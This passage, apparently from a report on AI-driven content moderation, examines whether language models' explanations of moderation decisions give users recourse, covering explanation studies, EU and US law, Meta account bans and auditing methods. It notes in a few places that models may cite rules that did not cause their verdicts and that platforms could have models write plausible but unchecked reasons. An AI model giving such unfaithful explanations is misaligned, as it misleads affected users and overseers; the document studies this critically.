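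Zhou and colleagues found that longer explanations and direct personal address were associated with less resistance after routine violations, but could backfire after serious ones. Messages that appealed to the good of the community did better in serious cases. Only 33 of the 480 combinations they tested remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests, so a platform shouldn't build its notices around any one of them.

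There is less research on whether users think a notice is fair. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gonçalves and colleagues in which pointing users to general guidelines made moderation seem less fair, while a transparent explanation increased trust. They also cite Molina and Sundar, who found in 2022 that trust depends partly on whether people think a human or a machine made the decision, and that letting users give feedback makes them feel more in control. These findings don't show how users will judge an LLM's explanation of its own decision. Fewer removals afterwards don't prove that users have accepted the rules either, because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, some may only have learned how to get around them.

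### A true reason that doesn't help

Suppose the Northside user's suspension lasts two weeks. The notice cited only Rule 4, so when the account reopens, the user deletes the comparison to rats and posts the rest:

> Keep the Northside lot out of the meeting. Ring their ringleader on 555-0142.

The forum removes this post too, because Rule 7 forbids publishing private phone numbers. The oldest violation has expired, but the other two still count, so the new one brings the total back to three. The forum suspends the account again, even though the user did what the notice implied.

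The notice was true, and it may even have been faithful, if the comparison led the model to cite Rule 4. But it gave the user no recourse, because the phone number alone was enough to forbid the post.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) studied this failure using rules for access control (who may open a file or run a program) and for US public benefits. It did not test rules for moderating social media, so the results may not apply to a forum.

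In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets over the $100,000 limit and owned a suitable home. Either fact alone made it ineligible. Gemma-4-12B, a small model from Google, explained the rejection by citing the assets and the correct regulation, but not the home. If the family brought its assets under the limit and applied again, the agency would reject it because of the home.

Arunkumar calls the missing property recourse validity. An explanation has this property if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision without changing what the person is asking for. Telling someone to apply for a different benefit doesn't count, and neither would telling the Northside user to write about a different topic.

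We can work out from the rules when an explanation will fail. A reason here is a minimal set of facts that is enough for a denial whatever the other facts are. To reverse the denial, the person has to change at least one fact in every reason, so the explanation must cite a changeable fact from each. The Northside post had two reasons against it, the comparison and the phone number. They had no fact in common, so an explanation that cited only one didn't tell the person enough to reverse the denial.

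Giving a single reason is enough only when one change by the user would fix every violation. If the user had written "Ring that rat on 555-0142", the insult and the phone number would have been in the same sentence, and a notice telling the user to delete that sentence would have worked.

The study covers seven rule systems. Two come from Cedar, a language for writing access rules, and two from Gatekeeper, which checks software before it runs on a company's servers. The other three are the US rules for food assistance, public housing and student aid. In six of the systems, no single reason gave recourse by itself in 95% to 100% of the denials that had at least two reasons. The exception was a set of Cedar rules in which the reasons all involved the person's role, so changing the role dealt with every reason at once.

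These percentages count every possible combination of facts equally, so they don't show how often real applicants are in this position. A forum's figure would depend on how often a post breaks two rules in separate places.

### What 20 models wrote

Arunkumar gave 20 models the rules, a request and the decision, and asked for two to four sentences explaining the denial for an audit log. Arunkumar also varied the prompt in several ways, and scored 141,750 explanations in total. Another language model listed the facts each explanation cited, and a program calculated whether changing those facts could reverse the decision. When Arunkumar checked 200 of the lists by hand, the result was the same for 95% of them.

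On the cases chosen for having several reasons, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave recourse 99% of the time. GPT-6 Luna had the lowest rate of the five frontier models, at 92%. Open models with 27 to 32 billion weights ranged from 44% to 97%, and those with 8 to 21 billion from 23% to 70%. Larger models didn't always score higher. Gemma-4-31B scored 97%, while the slightly larger Qwen3-32B scored only 54%. Letting four of the open models reason before answering raised their scores from 40–77% to 89–99%.

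The number of independent reasons made a large difference:

| Reasons for the denial | Smaller open models | Smaller open models, asked for every rule | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 89% | 96% | 100% |
| Two | 59% | 90% | 99% |
| Three | 33% | 71% | 98% |
| Four or more | 12% | 43% | 84% |

The bottom row comes from only 34 cases. Even so, the frontier models failed in about one in six cases with four or more reasons, though they rarely failed with two or three. In cases with four or more reasons, a working explanation had to cover 4.5 changes on average.

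An ordinary quality check would miss these failures. Arunkumar measured how often a check ranked an explanation that gave recourse above one that didn't, where guessing would score 0.5. Checking whether the explanation cited a true reason scored 0.93 for smaller models explaining denials with a single reason, but 0.49 across all 20 models for denials with several reasons. The check did no better than guessing on the second group because the explanations that failed usually cited true reasons too. Among explanations that gave at least one reason in full, 37% would have left the person denied.

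Language models acting as judges were also poor at identifying which explanations gave recourse when Arunkumar asked them whether the reasons were correct. Each of the three judges rated 84% to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5, and their ratings scored between 0.56 and 0.62 at identifying those that gave recourse. When Arunkumar asked whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B scored only 0.67. A forum that audits its notices should therefore ask a strong model whether the user could follow the notice and still lose the post.

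### Asking for every rule

Adding one sentence to the prompt, telling the model to name every rule that caused the denial, improved the scores of all 14 open models that had scored below 90%. The improvement ranged from 14 percentage points for Gemma-4-12B to 61 for Gemma-3-12B, which rose from 23% to 84%. The frontier models gained at most five points because they had little room to improve. Asking three of the smaller models what the person would need to change made almost no difference. Giving the same three models a computed list of all the reasons worked better than any change of wording.

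The Northside forum could easily copy the instruction. Its notice would then cite Rules 4 and 7, and the user would know to remove the phone number as well. But the models in the study were explaining decisions that a program had already worked out exactly. The forum's model has to find the violations itself, and in the SafePyramid tests, moderation models often got the full set wrong.

Longer explanations also have drawbacks. The smaller models gave 4.6 facts on average when asked for every rule, up from 3.3, and more of those facts were irrelevant. Readers of the GPT-3 explanations didn't always scroll to the end, and Zhou and colleagues found that elaborate notices could backfire after serious violations. A short list of the broken rules, with the offending words beside each, would probably help the user more than several paragraphs.

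An explanation with recourse validity may not tell people what to do, because it passes if any change to the facts it cites would work, even if it doesn't say which change. On the forum, for example, a user who learns only that "rats" broke Rule 4 might replace it with "cockroaches". Arunkumar therefore also tested the advice exactly as written. When 13 models addressed the person who made the request, their advice worked between 8% and 56% of the time, although 37% to 95% of their explanations had recourse validity.

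A model that can't see the rules is also at a disadvantage. Gemma-4-31B's score fell from 97% to 58% when Arunkumar gave it the request and the decision but not the policy. A support chatbot that sees only a removed post and its outcome would have much the same problem.

Some platforms will hesitate to name every rule and offending phrase, because spammers could use the details to avoid detection. Arunkumar acknowledges this risk for access control, but argues that people denied benefits should hear every reason, or at least hear that there is more than one. Most forum members are probably more like benefit applicants, since they want to take part and lose something each time they guess wrong.

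Sometimes nothing the person can change would reverse the decision. Depending on the programme, fixed facts such as citizenship were enough by themselves for a denial in 45% to 86% of the benefit denials with several reasons. The study didn't measure whether models tell applicants this. On the forum, rewording the post wouldn't lift the Northside user's suspension either.

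## What reasons does the law require, and from whom?

The Northside user may have a legal right to an explanation, depending on where they live. Laws differ in whom they bind and in whether they require the cause of a decision or only a valid justification for it. Suppose the user and the forum are both in the European Union, which has the most detailed rules.

### What a notice must contain

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied in full since February 2024. It puts its duties on the "provider of hosting services", which is the forum that stores users' posts, not the company that built the forum's model. Article 17 (Council of the EU, 2022) requires the provider to give a "clear and specific" statement of reasons when it removes a post, shows it to fewer people, cuts off payments or suspends an account. The duty applies whether the content is illegal or only breaks the provider's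 own rules.

Even the smallest services have this duty. The main exceptions are for deceptive bulk commercial content, such as spam, and for users whose contact details the service doesn't have. The duty may also not apply to volunteers who moderate a community independently, as many do on Reddit, because the DSA covers moderation by the service itself.

A statement about the Northside suspension might look like this:

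| What Article 17 requires | What the forum could write |
|---|---|
| The restriction and, where relevant, its duration | We removed your post and suspended your account for two weeks |
| The facts and circumstances relied on | Our own filter found the post. It was your third violation in 90 days, after two others 80 and 12 days ago |
| Any use of automated means | Software found the post, judged it and suspended your account |
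| The rule, and why the post breaks it | Rule 4 forbids comparing people to animals, and you wrote that a group of people "breed like rats" |
| Ways to challenge the decision | You can appeal to us or go to court |

This is much more useful than "violates Rule 4", because it also tells the user about the earlier violations.

The duty to name a rule and explain why the post breaks it requires a valid ground for the decision. The duty to state the facts "relied on in taking the decision" sounds closer to requiring the cause. Read literally, it would oblige the cooking forum to admit that its classifier had reacted to capital letters. But the forum could reply that it had relied on its rule against personal attacks and had only used the classifier to apply that rule.

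Other wording in Article 17 makes that reply easier to defend. A statement only has to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible", and it must, in particular, let the user challenge the decision effectively. A platform doesn't have to test whether its explanation matches what its model did. It must disclose that it used automated means, but the list of required contents doesn't include the model's name, the score or the threshold. "We used automated means" could describe a list of banned words or a large language model. The DSA also doesn't prohibit a platform from having a language model write the statement.

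### Who has to read a complaint

Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. If the complaint shows that the decision was wrong, the platform must reverse it. Either way, the platform must send a reasoned decision, made under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". Small companies, broadly those with fewer than 50 staff and a modest turnover, are exempt unless their platform is very large. A local forum like Northside's would probably be exempt, so any appeal it offers would be voluntary.

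It isn't clear how much people must be involved in handling complaints. A contribution to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that the text leaves room for them to supervise at a higher level, though it acknowledges that human review of every complaint might seem the natural reading. On that view, a platform could let a model decide thousands of complaints while a qualified employee checked samples and adjusted the system. The DSA's preamble gives some support to the stricter reading, since it describes complaint systems as "subject to human review where automated means are used", but that phrase could also refer to review of the system as a whole.

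The difference matters for Meta, whose language models had taken over about half of the review requests that used to go to people. If those requests include complaints from EU users, and no person looks at them individually, Meta's handling of them is legal only under the looser reading.

On platforms that aren't exempt, users can also take a dispute to a certified independent body under Article 21. The body normally has to decide within 90 days, and the platform pays the fees if the user wins. But the decision isn't binding, so the platform may refuse to restore the account even after losing.

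### The logic involved

EU data protection law gives some users a stronger claim to know what caused a decision. The EDPB (2025), the board of Europe's data protection authorities, says in its guidelines on the DSA that detecting and removing illegal content may involve processing personal data, so data protection law can apply. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 15 entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

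The EU's Court of Justice interpreted those words in February 2025, in *Dun and Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check found that she wasn't creditworthy. The Court ruled that she could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

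The word "actually" makes this a duty to give the cause, at least in outline. A good argument for refusing the contract would not satisfy that duty if the credit check had reached its result another way. The Court's suggestion also fits moderation. The forum could tell the Northside user that the account would have stayed open with two violations instead of three. For the language model's verdict, it could rerun the model on the post without the comparison to rats and report whether the verdict changed.

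Removing one post from a hobby forum may not affect anyone significantly enough for the right to apply. The right also would not apply if a moderator had seriously weighed the Northside case, because the decision would no longer be solely automated. The right matters more to someone who uses an account for work, as a Dutch case shows.

In October 2023, X made researcher Danny Mekić's account hard to find in searches after he posted about a proposed EU law on detecting child sexual abuse material. X's software had apparently mistaken a post about the law for a sign of the abuse itself. In July 2024, the Amsterdam District Court ruled for him in two cases. In one, it found that X's vague answers to him did not meet the DSA's requirements. In the other, it treated the restriction as an automated decision that significantly affected him, and ordered X to give him meaningful information about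 its logic. A rule against child abuse material could not justify the restriction, so the useful explanation was that the software had made a mistake.

The GDPR binds the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, which in moderation is usually the platform. But in the Austrian case, the duty fell on the credit agency that had produced the score, not on the phone company that refused the contract. The case is only a weak analogy for requiring a model's provider to explain a score that a platform simply adopts, because the credit agency ran its own scoring business, whereas the provider of a hosted model normally processes posts on the platform's instructions.

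A user who combines these rights may have to approach several institutions. The Northside user, for example, might complain to the forum about the rule, to a data protection authority about the logic and to a court about the suspension. De Gregorio and Demková compare remedies under the GDPR, the DSA and the EU's AI Act, and warn that new remedies add to the uncertainty about how people can use them.

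### What the model's provider owes

The AI Act imposes duties on the provider of a foundation model, but mostly for the benefit of other businesses. Article 53 requires the provider to give documentation to companies that build the model into their own systems, so that they understand what it can and can't do. The documentation must include the model's intended tasks, its architecture, the inputs it accepts, and the type and origin of its training data.

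This documentation could help the forum choose a model, but it wouldn't explain the Northside verdict because it describes the model in general. It might show that experts labelled the training examples, but not that they judged animal comparisons harshly. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from this duty unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A forum that downloads an open model may therefore have to rely on whatever its developer chooses to publish.

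Article 86 gives individuals a right to an explanation of some decisions made using AI, but it doesn't cover ordinary content moderation. It applies only to decisions based on certain high-risk systems, in areas such as recruitment, education, credit and policing. In those cases, people can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. A user might have a claim if an employer used such a system to reject them because of their posts, but not if a forum used AI to remove the posts.

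An amendment has in practice delayed even this limited right. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the Act's duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 and August 2028. Article 86 depends on the high-risk category, so it will probably have little effect before those dates. The amendment didn't delay the documentation duty in Article 53, which has applied to new models since August 2025.

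### The American explanation rules

The best-known attempts to require explanations in the United States came from Texas and Florida, where politicians accused platforms of suppressing conservative opinions. A 2021 Texas law required any large platform that removed a user's post to tell the user why and allow an appeal. A Florida law from the same year went further, requiring a "thorough rationale" within seven days and a "thorough explanation of the algorithms used" to flag the post.

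Florida's law therefore required platforms to give part of the cause of a decision as well as a ground for it. The Texas wording, "the reason the content was removed", could mean either the cause or the ground. Both laws applied to platforms, not to the providers of their models.

American courts have considered these rules mainly as burdens on the platforms' own freedom of speech. In 2022, one federal appeals court upheld the Texas law, while another blocked Florida's explanation rule. The court in the Florida case noted that YouTube had removed more than a billion comments in a single quarter, and that the law would have required a detailed notice for each removal, with large damages for failures.

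In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court set aside both judgments in July 2024 without deciding whether the explanation rules were constitutional. It told the lower courts to work out which services and activities the laws covered, and then whether the required explanations would unduly burden the platforms' expression. The cases then went back to the trial courts.

A language model can write a billion explanations far more easily than people can. If courts accept that, platforms may find it harder to argue that the volume of notices is too great a burden. But the cheapest way to comply would be to have a model write a plausible reason for each removal without checking whether it was the actual reason.

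The table compares the main duties:

| Rule | Who must explain | What they must give | Cause or valid ground? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 17 | The platform | Facts relied on, the rule and why it applies, any use of automation | A valid ground, with some facts about the cause |
| DSA, Article 20 | The platform, unless exempt | A reasoned decision on a complaint | A valid ground |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Whoever controls the data, usually the platform | The procedure and principles actually applied | The cause, in outline |
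| AI Act, Article 53 | The model's provider | General documentation for other businesses | Neither |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using a high-risk system | The system's role and the decision's main elements | Some of both, but seldom for moderation |
| Florida law | Large platforms | A rationale and the algorithms that flagged the post | Both |
| Texas law | Large platforms | The reason for the removal | Unclear |

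### What platforms report

The DSA also requires platforms, apart from exempt small ones, to send their statements of reasons to a public database that the European Commission manages. Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci analysed about 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms in the EU submitted in the database's first 100 days. They found that platforms only partly followed the database's design and that many records were inconsistent, with X's the worst. Rishabh Kaushal and colleagues studied records from November 2023 and found that platforms nearly always cited their own terms and hardly ever the law.

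These studies can show whether platforms fill in the form properly, but not whether the reasons they give are true. Platforms must leave personal data out of the database, so researchers usually can't compare a reason with the post it concerns. On the form, platforms state whether automation detected the content and whether the decision was fully, partly or not automated. A record for the Northside post could therefore be complete and correct without the threshold, the policy prompt or the kind of model.

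Platforms' heavy use of their own terms affects how users can dispute moderation decisions. A user can dispute a claim that a post is illegal by pointing to statutes and court rulings. When a platform instead cites its own rule against, say, "deceptive behaviour", it wrote the rule and also decides, at least at first, what the rule means.

Platforms' appeal systems have had problems too. In October 2025, the Commission announced preliminary findings that Facebook and Instagram had broken the DSA. It said they made it needlessly hard to report illegal content, and that their appeal systems didn't appear to let users explain why they disagreed or submit evidence. This would make even a good statement of reasons much less useful, because a user who learned from it that an earlier violation was a mistake couldn't say so in their appeal.

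### Banned without a usable reason

In July 2026, The New York Times reported on people whose Meta accounts had disappeared. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) retells the story of Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business from Portugal and had nearly a million followers. Meta told her in March that she had broken its rules on fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal, telling her, "You cannot request another review of this decision."

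Meta had given Hanson only a very broad ground. Since she was in Portugal, the DSA should have entitled her to more than that. If software alone rejected her appeal, as Constantin's account suggests, that would conflict with Article 20. Even if Meta wouldn't review the decision again, she could have taken it to an independent dispute body.

Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken over the accounts. If the hackers posted such material, Meta had a valid ground to act against them, but the break-in was what mattered to Rodney. She sent identity documents, complained to a US regulator and wrote to Meta staff on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the newspaper intervened.

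Meta gave even less explanation to Jasmine Ault, the Toronto woman who could reach only chatbots, telling her only that her Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules", according to Karadeglija. Ault hadn't posted on Facebook in years. She found a record of suspicious login attempts from shortly before the ban, and Meta had linked her phone number to someone in India. She suspects that someone tried to hack her account, but she can't confirm it without knowing what Meta's systems detected. She had also paid for a verified account, which Meta says includes help from human agents.

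More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have humans review appeals. Meta responded to the Times by citing its figure of 13% fewer mistakes than human staff, and said that older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about.

That means these five cases aren't evidence against Meta's newest models, since useless notices predate them. But the error rates don't address the petition's complaint. If human reviewers would have made 100 mistakes, the new tools would make 87 on the same cases, and each person affected by those 87 mistakes would still need a reason specific enough to challenge.

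Vague notices also make allegations of bias hard to settle. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, reports that Meta has blocked organisations and individuals without a clear reason, and that critics accuse it of censorship because the bans often affect queer and progressive accounts. The pattern may be real, or the cases that reach the critics may be unrepresentative. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing why Meta blocked those accounts and how it treated similar ones.

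### When only the cause will do

A platform that admits it acted by mistake has no valid ground to give for the action. On 17 October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. Wallace (2026) reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* that a Meta vice president first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day, the vice president wrote that Meta's security systems had detected "a Claude tool" reading profiles, posts and hashtags in intense bursts, and that automated protections had wrongly acted against the account.

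Engineers often need time to find out what happened, so the change in explanation doesn't show bad faith. But organisers who had received only the first explanation might have decided to post less, when the useful advice was to check what software was using the account.

A dispute in Brazil shows why a court might demand the cause of a moderation decision. Before the presidential runoff in October 2026, the campaign of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva accused Meta of restricting his posts and favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. Meta blamed technical errors and denied treating the candidates unequally. In its rulings, Brazil's electoral court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally and to explain how its AI tool handled content about each of them.

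The electoral prosecutor's office told the court that Meta hadn't fully complied. It argued that the errors varied by candidate and that this undermined Meta's explanation. Bolsonaro's campaign later said that Meta had treated it unfairly too. When Wallace wrote in early November, the court hadn't yet decided whether to fine Meta. Citing a rule for each restricted post wouldn't have settled this dispute, because the accusation was that Meta's systems treated one candidate's posts differently from the other's.

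### What the Oversight Board has asked for

The Oversight Board doesn't make law, but it can press Meta for explanations where the law requires little. On 4 June 2026, it published a ruling on permanent bans for targeting public figures, its first on the matter according to MLex's *Meta’s account bans raise human-rights concerns, its Oversight Board says* (2026). The Board recommended clear information, a fair appeals process, and coordination between platforms about accounts that credibly threaten violence. Bell (2026), in *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*, reported that the Board had "due process concerns" about how Meta handles bans.

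Language models also raise the problem of who sets the standards in practice. In March, Aswad and colleagues expressed concern that these models might effectively determine which speech stays online, without human rights "necessarily at their core". They asked companies to be clear about how they align their models with human rights standards, and to audit the models' performance.

The Oversight Board opened a wider inquiry on 1 October and plans to write guidance for all companies that moderate with language models. It has invited the public to suggest how platforms should explain the resulting decisions to users, how appeals should work, when a case should go to a person, and how to test and audit the systems. The Board does not specify in its announcement whether an explanation must describe what caused the decision. If it asks only for clearer explanations, a company could comply by making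 them more plausible, whether or not they describe the cause.

### Is a valid ground enough?

Under most of these rules, a valid ground is enough, and there is a serious case for that. *Content Moderation by LLM* (2024) argues that platforms should judge their moderation by its legitimacy, meaning whether people have good reason to accept it, as well as its accuracy. Easy cases need correct, fast and transparent decisions. In hard cases, where rules are vague or conflict, reasonable people disagree about the right answer. Whoever loses is more likely to accept the decision if the platform gives a good argument and lets them reply.

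The Northside post contains both types. Publishing a private phone number plainly breaks Rule 7, but moderators could disagree about whether "breed like rats" breaks Rule 4. A good explanation of the Rule 4 decision would discuss the rule's purpose, how the forum has treated similar posts and what the user said in reply. Describing the model's internal computations would add nothing to that explanation.

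*Content Moderation by LLM* goes further and recommends that language models write explanations for decisions that human moderators or older software made. Although such an explanation can't report what caused the decision, it can help the user understand the rule and prepare an appeal. But the article warns that a convincing yet misleading explanation isn't a valid justification. It suggests that regulators could let users contest a model's explanation, or require companies to be more open about how they developed the model.

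In 2019, John Zerilli and colleagues asked whether critics were unfairly holding algorithms to a stricter standard than people. A judge explains a ruling by citing facts, law and principles, and isn't expected to provide a record of what happened in their brain. People's explanations of their own choices can also be wrong, as the stocking experiment showed. Zerilli and colleagues argued that the kind of explanation people give one another should be enough for algorithms too, and that demanding more could deprive society of useful systems.

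They are right that few people need an account of a model's activations. But a judge's reasons also affect later rulings. The judge publishes them, other courts can follow or reject them, and lawyers will object if the judge ignores them in the next similar case. A moderation model that cites Rule 4 in one decision is under no such pressure to follow it in the next. In the experiments where researchers deleted or reversed the rule, guard models kept their verdicts, which suggests that some don't depend much on the rules they cite.

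A valid ground can also hide bias. Suppose the forum's model flags posts that compare people from Southside to animals but usually misses the same comparisons about people from Northside. Every notice it sends could cite Rule 4 correctly, and every appeal could fail on the merits. The unfairness would appear only when someone compared the removed posts with similar posts the model left up. US employment law addresses this problem. An employer can have a valid ground for dismissing someone and still lose in court if the worker proves that it was a pretext for discrimination.

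Errors can stay hidden in the same way. If the cooking forum always cites its rule on personal attacks when it removes posts, its staff may never learn that the classifier reacts to capitals. Members with sound complaints will get their posts back one at a time, but the classifier will keep making the same mistake. That mistake can affect every post the classifier judges, whereas a human moderator with the same habit would affect only the posts they read.

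Individual users therefore need a valid ground that covers every violation, along with the facts of what happened, such as the strike count and whether a person looked at the case. These facts are easy to provide because the platform already has them. A full account of the cause is harder to produce, might help spammers and would be of little use to most recipients. It is more useful to regulators, courts and auditors, who can compare many decisions. *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* offers a way to give them access. A company that claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the affected person may see.

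## What kind of explanation can be checked?

A model's account of its own verdict is hard to check because there is usually nothing to compare it with. The Northside forum can give the user an explanation that is easier to check by stating things it can look up in its records, find in the post, test by rerunning the model or work out from its rules. People then have to judge the rest, such as whether "breed like rats" breaks Rule 4.

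### Keeping a decision record

A decision record stores everything that went into one outcome. For the Northside post, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Post as the model saw it | The full text, with no earlier messages from the thread |
| Policy | The policy prompt, version 12 |
| Model | The exact version, reasoning effort and other settings |
| First filter | Score 0.71, threshold 0.60 |
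| Model's answer | "Violates Rule 4", with all the text the model wrote |
| Rules engine | The removal rule and the third-violation rule, version 31 |
| Account history | Violations 80 and 12 days earlier, with links to their records |
| Human actions | None before the suspension |
| Notice and appeal | The notice, when the forum sent it, and any appeal |

Software can fill in much of a notice from these fields. It can write "This was your third violation in 90 days" from the account history and "No person looked at your post before we suspended you" from the empty field for human actions, so a language model doesn't have to recall or guess anything. If the user disputes one of these sentences, staff can look up the entry behind it.

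The record needs exact dates because the rules for counting violations can be complicated. According to Meta's *Counting strikes*, for example, most violations don't count as strikes if the user posted the content more than 90 days ago. Meta may also count several removals as one strike if it didn't notify the user of each. A user who saw only the total couldn't tell whether Meta had followed these rules.

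Some platforms already plan to tell users more about moderation decisions. Bluesky's *Updates to Our Moderation Process* (2025) promised notices that state which policy the user violated, how severe the violation was, how many violations the user has in total, how close they are to the next penalty and when any suspension ends. Bluesky could promise this because it had begun tracking all of a user's violations in one place. The promised details don't include the offending words or whether software made the decision.

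A record is weak evidence if the forum can quietly rewrite it after a complaint. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a log that exposes such changes. Each entry carries a hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from the entry and the previous entry's hash. If someone alters an old entry, the later hashes no longer match. The forum could still recompute all the hashes, so storing copies of them with an outside timestamping service would help.

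The proposed log also covers decisions by staff. If Meta had kept one when it lowered its confidence threshold for Arabic content, an auditor could have found out who approved the change and why. Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source version to show that developers can add such a log to existing systems with little work. They acknowledge that the log offers traceability "but not causal explanation".

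Records also raise a privacy problem. The forum removed the Northside post partly to protect someone's phone number, but the record would still contain that number. Ojewale and colleagues suggest putting only hashes and redacted summaries in the main log and keeping the full text elsewhere under stricter access. A hash lets an auditor confirm that nobody has altered the stored post, but the model can't judge a post from its hash. The forum therefore has to keep the text for as long as the violation counts against the user or the user can appeal. After that it could delete the text and keep the rest of the record.

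### Naming the rule and quoting the words

A forum can ask its model to return the number of each rule that a post breaks, as OpenAI recommends for gpt-oss-safeguard, and to quote the words that break it. A simple program can then search the post for the quotation and the policy for the rule, which takes almost no computing time. If the model quotes "they are vermin" from a post that doesn't contain those words, or cites a Rule 9 that doesn't exist, the program rejects the answer before the user sees it.

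A person still has to judge whether the words break the rule, and people often disagree about that. Majumdar and colleagues took posts on which two models had given different verdicts and asked two people which model had better supported its verdict with quotations from the policy. The two people's agreement was 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A quotation at least shows the user and the moderator what they are arguing about. Quoting works less well when no particular words break the rule, as when someone harasses a person with twenty individually harmless messages, which the forum would then have to list.

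A platform can also track how reliable each rule is if the model cites a rule with each verdict. LEDGER, the method in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026), has the model cite a numbered rule from a "playbook" of about ten, which it receives along with the policy. LEDGER writes the playbook from a few hundred labelled examples, because official policies are too general to settle many borderline cases. The playbook lists exceptions before prohibitions and specifies when each rule doesn't apply.

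In a test on 500 posts from HateXplain, a collection of Twitter and Gab posts, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite cited a rule for 99.6% of the posts when it used the playbook. Its accuracy rose from 60.2% without the playbook to 68.6% with it. The playbook corrected 79 mistakes and caused 37 new ones.

LEDGER also counts how often the model is right when it cites each rule. On the training posts, the model was right 96 times and wrong 21 times when it cited one of the hate speech rules. When it cited one of the exceptions, it was right 30 times and wrong 33 times. Staff can use these figures to see which rule to rewrite, and a forum could send a moderator every verdict that cites a rule with a poor record.

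These counts depend on the rule named in the model's output, and some guard models have given the same verdicts after researchers deleted the rule named there. The playbook as a whole does affect verdicts, since adding it changed at least 116 of the 500. To find out whether a particular rule affects verdicts, an engineer would have to delete it and run the posts again.

### Running the case again

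The words a model quotes to explain its verdict may not have affected that verdict. The forum can test this by removing those words from the logged case and running the model again. Researchers use such counterfactual tests to compare models, but a platform can also apply them to a single user's post.

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, give two scores for this, each a share of the repeated runs:

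> Necessity = share of runs in which the output changes when the factor is removed
>
> Sufficiency = share of runs in which the output stays the same when only that factor is kept

Researchers at the bank BNY tested eight setups of Claude, GPT and Gemini models on 100 invented prompts. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages, such as profanity or a jailbreak attempt (text meant to make a chatbot ignore its rules). The model rated the prompt's risk from 1 to 5 and named the three factors that had most influenced its rating. The researchers then altered the prompts and ran each altered version three times.

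In 25.8% of cases, a factor the model hadn't named had a higher necessity score than the weakest one it had named. The same was true of sufficiency scores in 8.9% of cases. Models named jailbreak attempts most often, although harmful requests had more effect on their ratings. Pawar and colleagues conclude that an explanation is best treated as a set of claims to test.

Suppose the forum does this with the Northside post, running each version 100 times. It uses the original prompt for Rule 4. Because the model's verdict didn't mention Rule 7, the forum asks about that rule in a separate prompt. These are invented results:

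| Version of the post | Runs that find a Rule 4 violation | Runs that find a Rule 7 violation |
|---|---|---|
| Full post | 83 | 99 |
| Without "They breed like rats" | 6 | 99 |
| Without the phone number | 82 | 0 |
| Only "They breed like rats" | 80 | 0 |

The comparison to rats has a necessity score of 0.94 for Rule 4, because the model's answer differed from the original in 94 of the 100 runs without the comparison. But the answer also differed in 17 of the 100 runs on the unaltered post. A phrase with no effect would therefore score about 0.17, so the forum also has to rerun the model on the full post.

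The forum also has to test the rules separately, because violating either one is enough for a removal. Arunkumar points out that when several reasons are each enough on their own, each one has a necessity of zero.

A new run isn't the original run, so the test can show only how the model tends to treat the post, not what happened inside the model on the evening of the suspension. If the provider has since replaced the model, the test doesn't show how the original model tends to treat the post either. Using too few runs can also hide inconsistency. With three runs, a model that finds a violation 83% of the time would give the same answer all three times in more than half of all tests.

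Cost is a more serious obstacle. Majumdar and colleagues paid up to $63 to have a commercial model judge 4,000 posts under Bluesky's full policy, or about 1.6 cents per post. At that price, judging a billion posts once each would cost about $16 million, so a large platform couldn't run every case hundreds of times. The 800 runs in the table would cost about $13. The forum could afford that when a user contests a suspension, and it could test a random sample of its other decisions.

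### Working out the reasons from the rules

No one needs to test the rules engine, because its rules are written down. For the Northside post, they amount to this:

> Remove a post if it breaks Rule 4 or Rule 7.
>
> Suspend an account at its third violation in 90 days.

Software can apply these rules to different combinations of facts and list the changes that would have altered the outcome. The post would have stayed up only if it had contained neither the comparison nor the phone number. The account would have stayed open if either of the earlier violations hadn't counted.

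The list also shows the user what to appeal. Getting an earlier violation overturned would lift the suspension, but winning the argument about "breed like rats" wouldn't, because the phone number would still make the post a violation.

The calculation is exact, but it takes the model's findings as given, so it can't show why the model classified the post as breaking Rule 4. The calculation also requires engineering work, particularly on a platform with as many rules as Discord has.

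Arunkumar recommends building explanations of eligibility decisions this way, using a language model only to put the computed reasons into words. When three small models received every reason for a denial, 95% of their explanations gave the person recourse. But the wording can still be wrong. When the same models received only a list of the facts that had to change, people who followed their advice exactly would have succeeded in 30% to 69% of cases.

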